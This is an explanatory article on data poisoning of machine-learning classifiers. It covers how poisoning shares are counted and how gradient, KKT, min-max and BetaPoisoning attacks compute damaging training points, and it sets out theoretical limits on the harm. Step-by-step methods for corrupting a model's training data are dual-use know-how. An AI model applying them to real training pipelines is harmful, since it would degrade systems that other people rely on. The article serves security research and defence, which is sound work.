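# Data poisoning of classifiers: how the share of malicious training points and the complexity of the model determine the damage

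## What poisoning is, and how contamination and complexity are measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It learns its sorting rule from a collection of labelled examples, the training set, so anyone who can add examples to that set can influence the rule. Attackers can often do this without breaking into the system. If a service learns from what its users submit, an attacker only needs to open an account, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observed in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail also trains on mail that spammers write. If spammers fill their messages with words from ordinary correspondence, those words gradually stop helping the filter tell spam from legitimate mail.

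A poisoning point is a training example that an attacker adds or alters to harm the model. Clean data are data the attacker has not touched. The harm depends partly on the share of poisoning points in the training set and on how closely the model can fit its training data. Published figures for this share follow three different conventions, and the settings that control how closely a model fits its data mean different things in different learning algorithms.

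### How a classifier learns

Most of the work on this question uses two classes, with labels −1 and +1. An input is a list of numbers $x$, called features: the brightness of each pixel in an image, say, or the count of each word in an email. A linear classifier computes a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant, and it answers with the sign of the score. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more.

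Training means choosing $w$ and $b$. The algorithm looks for the values that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the average loss, which measures how badly the model does on the $n$ training examples. The other term is the regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. A model with large weights can switch from one answer to the other when the input changes slightly, which lets it fit difficult individual examples. A large $\lambda$ gives a smoother and simpler model that misclassifies some of those examples.

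The experiments repeatedly use three linear learners, which differ in their loss $\ell$. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero when an example is on the correct side with a score of magnitude at least 1, and rises linearly as $y f(x)$ falls below 1. Logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, uses $\log(1 + \exp(-y f(x)))$, which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth and always above zero. The ridge classifier treats the labels as numbers to predict and uses the squared difference, $(y - f(x))^2$.

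| Score, counted as positive when correct | Hinge (SVM) | Logistic | Squared (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct, confident) | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.5 (correct, barely) | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| −3 (wrong, confident) | 4 | 3.05 | 16 |

A poisoning point typically resembles the bottom row when scored by a model trained only on clean data. Training on the point then shifts the boundary to reduce its loss, which makes the fit to the clean examples somewhat worse. Under the hinge and logistic losses, the pull of a badly misclassified point levels off as the point moves further from the boundary, while under the squared loss it keeps growing. The squared loss also penalizes confident correct answers, because it treats the label as a quantity.

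*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) uses the usual textbook form of the SVM, in which training minimises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is the hinge loss of example $i$. Shrinking $w$ widens the margin, the ideally empty strip on either side of the boundary, and $C$ sets the penalty for examples that intrude on it. Dividing the expression by $Cn$ recovers the earlier formula with $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$, so a large $C$ means weak regularisation. Adding poisoning points while holding $C$ fixed also weakens the regularisation slightly. With $C = 0.01$, $\lambda$ is 0.2 for 500 examples and 0.16 for 625.

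An SVM's weight vector is a sum over training examples, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. Each coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$, whether the example is genuine or poisoned. Examples well outside the margin on the correct side have a coefficient of zero, so removing them would not change the solution. Examples that violate the margin have a coefficient of $C$.

### Kernels and the RBF width

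A straight boundary suits some problems badly. Substituting the sum above into the score shows that a linear SVM uses the training data only through products $x_i \cdot x$, which measure how similar the new input is to each training example. A kernel classifier puts another similarity function $k$ in their place:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b .$$

For suitable functions $k$, this is equivalent to running a linear classifier in a transformed feature space without constructing that space explicitly. The boundary is flat in the transformed space but can be curved in the original one.

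The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, faster when $\gamma$ is larger. For two images whose squared distance is 100, the similarity is 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.001$, 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.01$, and nearly 0 with $\gamma = 0.1$. With a large $\gamma$, the kernel is narrow and each training example influences only the classification of nearby points, so the boundary can bend around small groups of points. Reducing $\gamma$ widens the kernel and makes the boundary flatter.

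### Settings that control complexity

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines model complexity as the capacity of a learning algorithm to fit its training data. Experimenters change the settings that control this capacity and compare a simple and a complex version of the same learner, rather than measuring capacity directly. The paper's poisoning tests on handwritten digits used the following pairs.

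| Learner | Setting | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | $C$ | 0.01 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | $C$ | 0.01 | 10 |
| Ridge classifier | $\alpha$ | 100 | 10 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | $C$, with $\gamma = 0.01$ in both | 1 | 100 |

The ridge penalty $\alpha$ multiplies the size of the weights, so increasing it gives a simpler model, the opposite of increasing $C$. The two RBF models differ only in $C$ and have the same kernel width, so comparing them tests the effect of regularisation but not of kernel width.

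The table also shows why Demontis and colleagues insist on comparing complexity only between models from one learning algorithm. The simple and complex models differ ten-thousandfold in $C$ for the linear SVM and tenfold in $\alpha$ for ridge, and there is no way to convert one scale to the other. Even values of $C$ are not comparable between the linear and RBF SVMs. The simpler RBF SVM has $C = 1$, a hundred times the value for the simpler linear SVM, and its $C$ multiplies losses in a different feature space. A finding that a simple SVM withstands an attack better than a complex SVM is therefore meaningful, but a ranking of an SVM against a ridge classifier by complexity is not.

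Papers also differ in how they write the strength of regularisation. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) penalises either the squares of the weights (L2 regularisation) or their absolute values (L1, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero). It writes the strength of the penalty as $e^{\lambda}$, so regularisation is switched off when $\lambda$ is minus infinity rather than zero. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses $\lambda$ for the strength itself and sets it to 0.09 for most of its datasets. By the conversion above, that would correspond to a $C$ of about 0.02 on 500 examples, close to the simple end of the linear SVM pair.

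### What the attacker wants

Attackers can pursue quite different ends with the same means. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, distinguish three:

- Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error on clean test data in general. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the system useless to everyone.
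- Targeted poisoning aims to get particular test inputs wrong while the rest of the model's behaviour stays normal.
- Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so that the model assigns any input with the trigger to a class of the attacker's choosing.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input that must carry the trigger. Security researchers also call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack, and targeted and backdoor poisoning integrity attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same three categories, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoor attacks as targeted attacks.

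A tiny dose of poison that suffices for a targeted or backdoor attack is little evidence of how much an indiscriminate attack needs, because changing the answer on one chosen image is a far more modest aim than spoiling thousands of answers. The relation between contamination, complexity and general error concerns indiscriminate attacks, and the natural way to measure their damage is to compare the model's error on clean test data with and without the poison. Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the increase in error exceeds the proportion of poison that the attacker put in.

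The simplest attack is a label flip, in which the attacker takes genuine examples and gives them the wrong label. Stronger attacks also adjust the features, using optimisation to find the most damaging values. In both cases, the poisoned points must stay within a constraint set, the inputs that the system would accept, such as pixel values between 0 and 1 or whole-number word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add points but not modify existing ones, reasoning that systems constantly take in new reviews and feedback, whereas changing stored data would require breaking into the system.

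### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the clean training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. The attacker in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, also sees the test set used to measure the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concede that such assumptions are unrealistic in most cases, but defend them as the way to study the worst case. Steinhardt and colleagues add the standard argument from computer security that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design, because a determined attacker can often work the design out.

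An attacker without this knowledge can use a surrogate model. In the version that Demontis and colleagues test, the attacker knows which features the model uses but not its training data or the type of classifier, and cannot query the real system. The attacker collects a separate dataset from the same kind of source, trains a surrogate on it, and computes poisoning points that harm the surrogate, hoping they will also harm the real model.

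A white-box experiment shows how much damage one strong attack achieved, but a better attack may exist. Demontis and colleagues describe white-box results as a ceiling on the possible damage, which is correct only if the search finds the best possible attack. The usual searches improve the attack step by step and can stop at a local maximum. Demontis and colleagues also report cases in which points computed on a surrogate model did more harm than white-box ones.

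### Three ways of counting the poison

Suppose an attacker adds $m$ points to $n$ clean ones. The contamination rate is the share of poisoning points in the final training set, $m/(n+m)$. Many papers report the ratio to the clean data instead, $\varepsilon = m/n$. The two are linked by

$$\text{share} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

a conversion that Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) spell out in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Other experimenters add nothing and replace clean points with poisoned ones, so that the training set keeps its size and loses genuine data as the poison rises.

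Demontis and colleagues add up to 125 poisoning points to 500 training images and call this 20%, which is the share of the final set (125 of 625). Relative to the clean images, the same attack is 25%. Their general description of the attack, which adds $\alpha n$ points for a fraction $\alpha$, suggests the ratio of poisoning points to clean points, but the 20% in their experiment matches only the share of the final set. Koh and colleagues, Suya and colleagues, and Steinhardt and colleagues all use the ratio to clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replace training points instead of adding them, in batches of 350, up to 1,750 of 5,000.

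| Attack | Reported figure | Share of final set | Ratio to clean points in final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues: 125 added to 500 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Koh and colleagues; Suya and colleagues: 3 added per 100 clean | 3% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues: 30 added per 100 clean | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| As many added as there are clean points | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues: 1,750 of 5,000 replaced | 35% | 35% | 54% |

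The conventions give similar figures when poisoning is a few per cent, but at high doses they differ enough to reverse a comparison between papers. A reported 30% is a lighter dose than a reported 25% if the first is a ratio of poisoned to clean points and the second is a share of the whole training set. A ratio can also exceed 100%, as in some studies cited by Lu and colleagues, which means the attacker supplies more than half of the training data. Cinà and colleagues class attacks as small up to 10% of the training set and medium up to 30%.

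Replacing clean points with poisoned ones also removes clean data. After 1,750 replacements in a training set of 5,000, the learner has 3,250 clean examples left. An attacker who could only add points would need about 2,690 of them to reach the same 35% share, and the learner would still have all 5,000 clean examples. Some of the harm in a replacement experiment could therefore come from the missing data, though that part is probably small when thousands of easy examples remain. Every copy of a poisoning point counts toward contamination, and Koh and colleagues show that a strong attack can consist of many copies of just two distinct points.

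### The datasets

Nearly all of these studies use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, which experimenters divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. They then train the classifier to tell two digits apart: 8 and 9 for Demontis and colleagues, 0 and 8 for Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, and 1 and 7 for Steinhardt and colleagues. Suya and colleagues add 4 and 9, an easier pair to poison, and 6 and 9, a harder one. Researchers use MNIST partly because the limits on pixel values provide a ready-made constraint set and anyone can see how far a poisoning digit has strayed from a real one.

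Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) consists of photographs of famous people from the internet. Demontis and colleagues keep the six people with the most images and divide them into two classes. One class is the person with the most images, 530, and the other is the remaining five people, with 758 images in total. A classifier that always chose the five-person class would be wrong on 41% of these images, which is a useful baseline for judging error rates under attack. The baseline for evenly balanced digit pairs is 50%.

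Other datasets mainly show how much the outcome depends on the data. Dogfish, used for distinguishing pictures of dogs from pictures of fish, has few examples and many features. Enron contains spam and legitimate emails, represented as word counts. Adult contains census records used to predict whether a person's income is high; a linear SVM misclassifies more than a fifth of them without any attack. In addition to digits, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use two-class versions of Fashion-MNIST (trousers and pullovers) and CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and frogs, with 3,072 features).

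The small size of these problems affects the results. The digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues train on 500 images with 784 features, so a linear model has more weights than examples. With weak regularisation it can fit many wrong labels along with the right ones, and the difference between simple and complex models may be larger than it would be with fifty times the data. Their face experiments draw 300 images each for training, validation and testing from a pool of 1,288, and repeat this ten times. The repetitions necessarily share most of their images, so they provide less evidence than ten independent runs would. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying on heavily cut-down versions of MNIST. They also report a related problem with Dogfish, where an attacker who sees the test set can tailor the poison to those images, so the error on them overstates the error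 on new ones.

Two-class experiments also reveal little about how an attack distributes errors among classes, because every error confuses the same two classes. An attack on a system with a thousand classes could ruin accuracy on a few of them and leave the average almost unchanged. Most of the experiments also omit steps that real training data go through, such as the removal of duplicates or human checks. Suya and colleagues still defend the focus on linear models, because malware detectors and recommendation systems use them, commercial platforms train them on top of features from larger networks, and researchers did not yet understand poisoning well even in this simplest case.

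## How damaging training points are computed

Most experiments on linear and kernel classifiers optimise the features of each poisoning point instead of only flipping labels. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) developed the standard method for SVMs. Most later methods either speed up or avoid one of its steps.

### Training inside an optimisation

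To find out how harmful a candidate point is, the attacker has to train the model with the point included and then measure the loss on clean examples held out of training. The most harmful point solves

$$\max_{x_c}\; V\big(w^*(x_c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(x_c)=\arg\min_{w} J(w,x_c).$$

Here $x_c$ holds the features of the poisoning point and must stay in the constraint set. The attacker fixes the point's label $y_c$ in advance. $J$ is the training objective, loss plus regularisation, computed on the clean data and the poisoning point. $w^*$ contains all the trained parameters, including the constant $b$, and $V$ is the loss on the held-out examples. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation (the training) sits inside another (the attack).

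The attacker maximises the loss rather than the error rate because the error rate changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. In a two-dimensional example, Biggio and colleagues mapped both quantities for every position of the poisoning point in a square and found that the loss was a good proxy for the error. Such a map is infeasible for a digit with 784 pixels because every candidate requires a training run. The attacker therefore needs a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the pixels.

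### Deriving the gradient

The held-out loss does not contain $x_c$ directly. Moving the poisoning point changes the trained parameters, and these change the loss, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{x_c}V=\left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w V .$$

The factor $\nabla_w V$ is easy to compute. The other factor, the response of the trained parameters to a small move of the point, is harder, because there is usually no formula for $w^*$. But training ends where the gradient of the training objective is zero:

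$$\nabla_w J\big(w^*(x_c),x_c\big)=0 .$$

This holds wherever the attacker puts the point, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $x_c$ is also zero. The point enters the expression twice, directly and through $w^*$, which gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w J+\left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}H=0,\qquad H=\nabla_w^2 J .$$

Solving for the response and substituting it into the chain rule yields

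$$\nabla_{x_c}V=-\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w J\big)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_w V .$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with $\nabla_w V$, the change of parameters that would raise the held-out loss fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective and measures its curvature. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ converts a push on the parameters into the resulting movement of the minimum, which is larger where the curvature is lower. The mixed derivative $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w J$ measures how the poisoning point's push on the parameters changes when one of its pixels changes.

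Regularisation affects $H$ because the penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. With 500 training images and 784 pixels, there are at least 284 directions in which the images add no curvature and only the penalty constrains the weights. A single point contributes about $1/n$ of the average loss, so its effect in those directions is proportional to $1/(\lambda n)$, which is the SVM's $C$. The derivation treats the regularisation strength as fixed, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the learner choose it again after each change to the poison.

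Demontis and colleagues worked the formula out for logistic regression. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to the label the poisoning point carries. Leaving out the constant $b$ and using the scaling with $C$, the two matrices are

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w J=C\big[-(1-p_c)\,y_c I+p_c(1-p_c)\,w x_c^{\top}\big],\qquad H=I+C\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The first term in the bracket depends on how badly the model fits the false label. If the point has a score of 3 on the wrong side, $p_c$ is 0.05 and the factor $1-p_c$ is 0.95. With the same score on the right side, the factor falls to 0.05. A point that the model already fits is therefore of little use to the attacker.

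### The support vector machine

The general formula works poorly for the SVM because the hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and $H$ reduces to the regularisation term. Koh and colleagues found the resulting gradient a very poor guide and replaced the hinge with a smooth approximation. Biggio and colleagues instead work with the coefficients $\alpha_i$. Error points violate the margin and have a coefficient of $C$, while reserve points are safely outside it and have a coefficient of zero. The rest, called margin points, lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where $y f(x)=1$, and have coefficients in between.

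Suppose the poisoning point is an error point and the attacker moves it slightly. The other error points stay at $C$ and the reserve points stay at zero, so only the margin points' coefficients and the constant $b$ can adjust. They have to keep every margin point on the edge of the margin and keep the sum of all $\alpha_i y_i$ at zero. Writing $a_s=\alpha_s y_s$ for the margin points, these conditions give a set of linear equations:

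$$\begin{bmatrix}K_{ss}&\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^{\top}&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}da\\ db\end{bmatrix}=-\alpha_c y_c\begin{bmatrix}dk_{sc}\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

$K_{ss}$ contains the similarities between margin points, and $dk_{sc}$ is the change in their similarity to the poisoning point. The matrix on the left does the job of the Hessian. Once the attacker has solved for $da$ and $db$, the change in the score of a held-out example $x_v$ is

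$$df(x_v)=\alpha_c y_c\,dk(x_v,x_c)+\sum_s da_s\,k(x_s,x_v)+db .$$

Only held-out examples with a positive hinge loss contribute to the gradient.

Every term on the right is proportional to $\alpha_c$. If the poisoning point is a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ is zero and so is the gradient. Moving the point slightly then leaves the SVM unchanged, so the gradient can't indicate which way the search should move it.

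The poisoning point's features appear only inside the similarities $k(x_i,x_c)$, so to attack a different kernel, the attacker needs only that kernel's derivative. The derivative is $x_i$ for the linear kernel and $2\gamma\,k(x_i,x_c)(x_i-x_c)$ for the RBF kernel, where it approaches zero when the poisoning point is far from the example. The attacker never has to construct a point in the transformed feature space and then find a corresponding image, which was an obstacle for earlier attacks on kernel methods.

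The most damaging position for a malicious point also depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, the harm can keep growing as the point moves away from the data, so the attack has to limit where the point can go. In the two-dimensional example, the search ended in a corner of the permitted square for the linear SVM and at a local maximum for the RBF SVM.

### From a flipped label to a finished point

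To attack a classifier that separates 7s from 1s, the attacker copies a genuine 7, labels it 1, adds it to the training set and trains the model. Because the label contradicts the image, the copy normally becomes an error point. The attacker then computes the gradient, changes all the pixels by a small step in that direction, and sets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1. The attacker retrains the model and repeats these steps, starting from the gradient, until the held-out loss stops rising appreciably.

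If the starting image lies too close to the 1s, it may turn into a reserve point on the way, which halts the search. The SVM gradient is valid only as long as no training example moves from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues take many tiny steps of fixed size and update the previous SVM solution after each one rather than training from scratch. Demontis and colleagues search for a good step size in every round and typically need about a hundred rounds per point. For larger attacks, researchers usually optimise one point at a time, sometimes passing over the whole set more than once.

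The poisoning digits that Biggio and colleagues optimised look like blurred versions of the originals, with changes that make them look more like their false label. The lower stroke of the 7 straightens until the digit resembles a 1, the bottom of a 9 labelled 8 becomes rounder, and a 4 labelled 0 gains a ring of noise around its outline. How far a digit changes depends on the model under attack. Demontis and colleagues found that digits optimised against complex SVMs were almost identical to the starting images, whereas those optimised against simple SVMs were visibly altered. They attribute this to complex models having local maxima closer to the starting point.

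Random label flips are the natural baseline for measuring what the attacker gains by computing optimised points. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, added 10 poisoning points to 1,000 training images of three digits. Optimised points raised the error of a logistic regression classifier from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it only to 2.1%.

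### Reducing the cost of the gradient

Inverting the Hessian directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. A linear digit classifier with 785 parameters has a Hessian of about 616,000 entries, which is small enough to invert directly. The small convolutional network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 parameters, and its Hessian would take up roughly 800 gigabytes.

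The attacker can avoid forming the matrix by solving $Hv=\nabla_w V$ for the vector $v$ with an iterative method. This method needs only products of $H$ with a vector, which the attacker can estimate from the difference between two gradients. It still assumes that training has continued until the gradient is almost exactly zero, but neural network training usually stops well before that.

Back-gradient optimisation, named in the title of their paper, does not need this assumption. The attacker runs a limited number of training steps (60 for logistic regression on ten digits) and then traces them backwards, adding up the effect of the poisoning point on each step. Reconstructing the steps in reverse order avoids having to store them in memory. The method works for any learner that updates its parameters smoothly, including neural networks.

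Two recent papers address the same bottleneck. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) replaces the inverse Hessian with a structured approximation that takes less compute, and includes poisoning on MNIST among its tests. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) combines the two levels into one by adding the zero-gradient condition to the attacker's problem as a constraint. It measures the harm on the clean training data rather than on held-out examples.

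### Choosing the damaged model first

Another family of attacks starts by choosing the bad parameters that the model should learn. With these fixed, the zero-gradient condition becomes an equation for the poisoning points, and the attacker can search for them without retraining the model at every step. Koh and colleagues call their version the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. To find target parameters, they train models on the clean data plus several copies of test examples with flipped labels. A good target has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If that loss were high, a small amount of poison could not make the model learn the target. For an SVM, if the split of the poison between the two classes is fixed, the remaining problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

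The min-max attack by Koh and colleagues, which improves on one by Steinhardt and colleagues, changes the attacker's objective to the total loss on clean and poisoned data together. This total is never less than the loss on the clean data alone. The attacker maximises it while the learner minimises it, which makes the problem tractable. The attack repeatedly adds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model. When the share of poisoned points is small, this can fail because the learner may misfit a few extreme points and still classify clean data correctly. Koh and colleagues therefore admit only points that have a low loss under the target parameters. The attack suits only indiscriminate poisoning, because it uses the training loss as a substitute for the test loss.

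The paper uses the Enron spam data to compare these two attacks with an influence attack, which follows the gradient derived above. Each attack adds 3 poisoning points per 100 clean ones and has to get past filters that remove unusual examples.

| Attack | Time to reach 17% error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes | 18.3% |
| Min-max | 28 minutes | 23.7% |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.5% |

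The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one run on a graphics processor. But it needs no target parameters and, unlike the KKT attack, does not depend on the attacker's problem being convex.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, also begin with a target model. In each round they train a model on the data collected so far, look for the point where its loss exceeds the target's by the most, and add that point to the data. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, they prove that the trained model approaches any attainable target as the number of points grows. The attacker can stop at any time, whereas the KKT attack needs the number of points in advance and has to start again if that number changes. Gradient cancelling, which Lu and colleagues use, also aims at chosen parameters. None of these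 methods determines which target is best, and the quality of the attack depends heavily on that choice.

### A cheap substitute for linear models

Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether poisoning linear classifiers requires any of this computation. Their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, does not use the model. It finds where examples of one class are most densely packed and puts a point with the opposite label there. The result is a very typical image with the wrong label, which makes it hard for a straight boundary to separate the classes.

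Each candidate point is a weighted combination of a few randomly chosen examples, and the search adjusts only the weights instead of every pixel value. About 15 examples were enough for MNIST, which has 784 pixel values per image, and about 30 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. To estimate the density at a candidate, the method adds up a bell-shaped function of the distance from the candidate to each example of the class. The attacker needs a separate sample of the same kind of data, but not the training set or any retraining.

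Cinà and colleagues compared it with the gradient attacks of Biggio and colleagues on linear SVMs and of Demontis and colleagues on logistic regression. They used two pairs of classes from each dataset, with 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10, and ran every experiment at $C=1$ and $C=100$. The times below are for producing enough malicious points to make up 20% of the final training set, and the ranges cover both class pairs and both values of $C$.

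| Dataset and learner | Two-level attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | 123–168 s | about 11 s |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 261–460 s | about 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, SVM | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

In the most extreme case, the gradient attack took almost five hours and the heuristic less than seven seconds. On MNIST the two did comparable damage, and the heuristic did more in some of the tests with weak regularisation. The CIFAR-10 results were similar. The experiments are small, with five repetitions each, and cover only linear models. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) also describes the heuristic as effective on linear models, and proposes defences that exploit the regular way it places its points.

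### Why surviving an attack does not prove robustness

In the two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, BetaPoisoning puts its point far from the position that maximises the held-out loss. A gradient search that found the true maximum with full knowledge of the model should do at least as much damage as this crude heuristic, which ignores the model. Where the heuristic does more damage, the search most likely stopped at a poor local maximum or produced a weak combination by optimising the points one by one.

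With 30 poisoning points per 100 clean ones on MNIST 1s and 7s, the influence attack of Koh and colleagues raised the test error by 7.5 percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues had used a specialised optimisation method to raise it by 39 percentage points with the same proportion of poisoning points. Koh and colleagues suggest that the gap could be due to badly tuned steps, a bad starting point, or a weakness of gradient search when the proportion of poisoning points is high.

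Suya and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model on the Dogfish data by adding 181 points to 1,800 clean ones. The model's accuracy was 98.5% without poison and 99.5% under the KKT attack. Under their own attack, with the same target model and number of points, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The KKT problem is not convex for the logistic loss, and the search fails. Someone who had tried only the KKT attack might have concluded that the model was robust.

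The harm a search achieves is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible harm. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable to that dose under those assumptions, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search was poor. For example, when Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 10 optimised points, its error hardly rose, and they present this only as a sign that deep networks may be more resilient.

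Comparisons between models have a related weakness, because the search may come closer to the maximum for one model than for another. Demontis and colleagues suggest that points computed on a smoother surrogate sometimes do more damage than white-box points because the search finds better maxima on the surrogate. If irregular loss surfaces do hinder the search, white-box tests would tend to understate the harm more for complex models than for simple ones.

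Suya and colleagues calculate a minimum number of points needed to produce a particular damaged model. For an SVM on MNIST 1s and 7s with a target error of about 10%, their attack used 5,458 points, and no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 3,850. That minimum applies only to that model, and a different model with the same error might require fewer points. Proving robustness requires an upper limit on the harm that any permitted set of points could cause. Steinhardt and colleagues derive such a limit from the min-max formulation under additional assumptions about the data and the filter.

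## Theory: how much harm a given share of bad points can do

Attacks give only lower bounds on the possible harm, so theorists have looked for its limits in two ways. Some ask what error the best possible learner can guarantee when an attacker controls a given share of its data. Others ask how many poisoned points an attacker needs to make a particular learner adopt a particular bad model.

### What no learner can guarantee

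Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper whose first version appeared in 1988, studied a learner that receives each training example from an attacker with probability $b$. (In this section $b$ is the contamination rate, not the constant in a classifier's score.) The attacker knows the correct rule, the distribution of the clean data and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Theorists call this malicious noise. It corresponds to an attacker who adds points to a training set but cannot choose which clean points to remove. For all but trivial problems, Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error on clean data below

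$$\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner but have different correct answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training examples are poisoned, and one input, $u$, makes up a quarter of the clean data. In situation A, the correct label of $u$ is +1, and the attacker submits copies of $u$ labelled −1. In situation B, the correct label is −1, and the attacker submits copies labelled +1.

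| Training examples | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ labelled +1 | 200, clean | 200, poisoned |
| $u$ labelled −1 | 200, poisoned | 200, clean |
| All other inputs | 600, clean | 600, clean |

The learner receives the same 1,000 examples in both situations. Whichever label it gives $u$, it misclassifies 25% of the clean data in one of them. In general, if $u$ has a share $q$ of the clean data, the situations match when $(1-b)q=b$, which gives $q=b/(1-b)$. This is a simplified version of Kearns and Li's construction, which uses four inputs because their learner can request positive and negative examples separately.

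The bound is 5.3% at a contamination rate of 5%, 11.1% at 10% and 25% at 20%. At one third it reaches 50%, no better than guessing. The bound equals the ratio of poisoned to clean points, $m/n$, which Suya and colleagues use as their threshold for an effective attack. They therefore count an attack as effective only if it does more damage than an ideal learner might suffer on the least favourable data.

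Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the two situations still match even with a million examples. *Sample-efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) shows that if the contamination rate is $\Delta$ below the highest rate compatible with a target error $q$, the learner needs at least on the order of $q/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the model's capacity, which for a linear classifier is about the number of weights. Capacity therefore affects how much data the learner needs, but not the highest contamination rate it can tolerate.

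Random guessing can reduce the damage. A classifier that labels $u$ at random each time, choosing either label with equal probability, is wrong on half of those inputs, or 12.5% of the clean data in the example. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the bound of $b/(1-b)$ applies to deterministic classifiers.

A learner with unlimited computing time can get close to the bound by choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples. If 50 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the correct rule contradicts at most those 50, so the chosen rule also contradicts at most 50 examples. Even if all of those are clean, the rule misclassifies only 50 of the 950 clean examples, or 5.3%. With enough data, its error on new examples will be similar. Kearns and Li state a looser guarantee for this method, an error of about four times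 the contamination rate.

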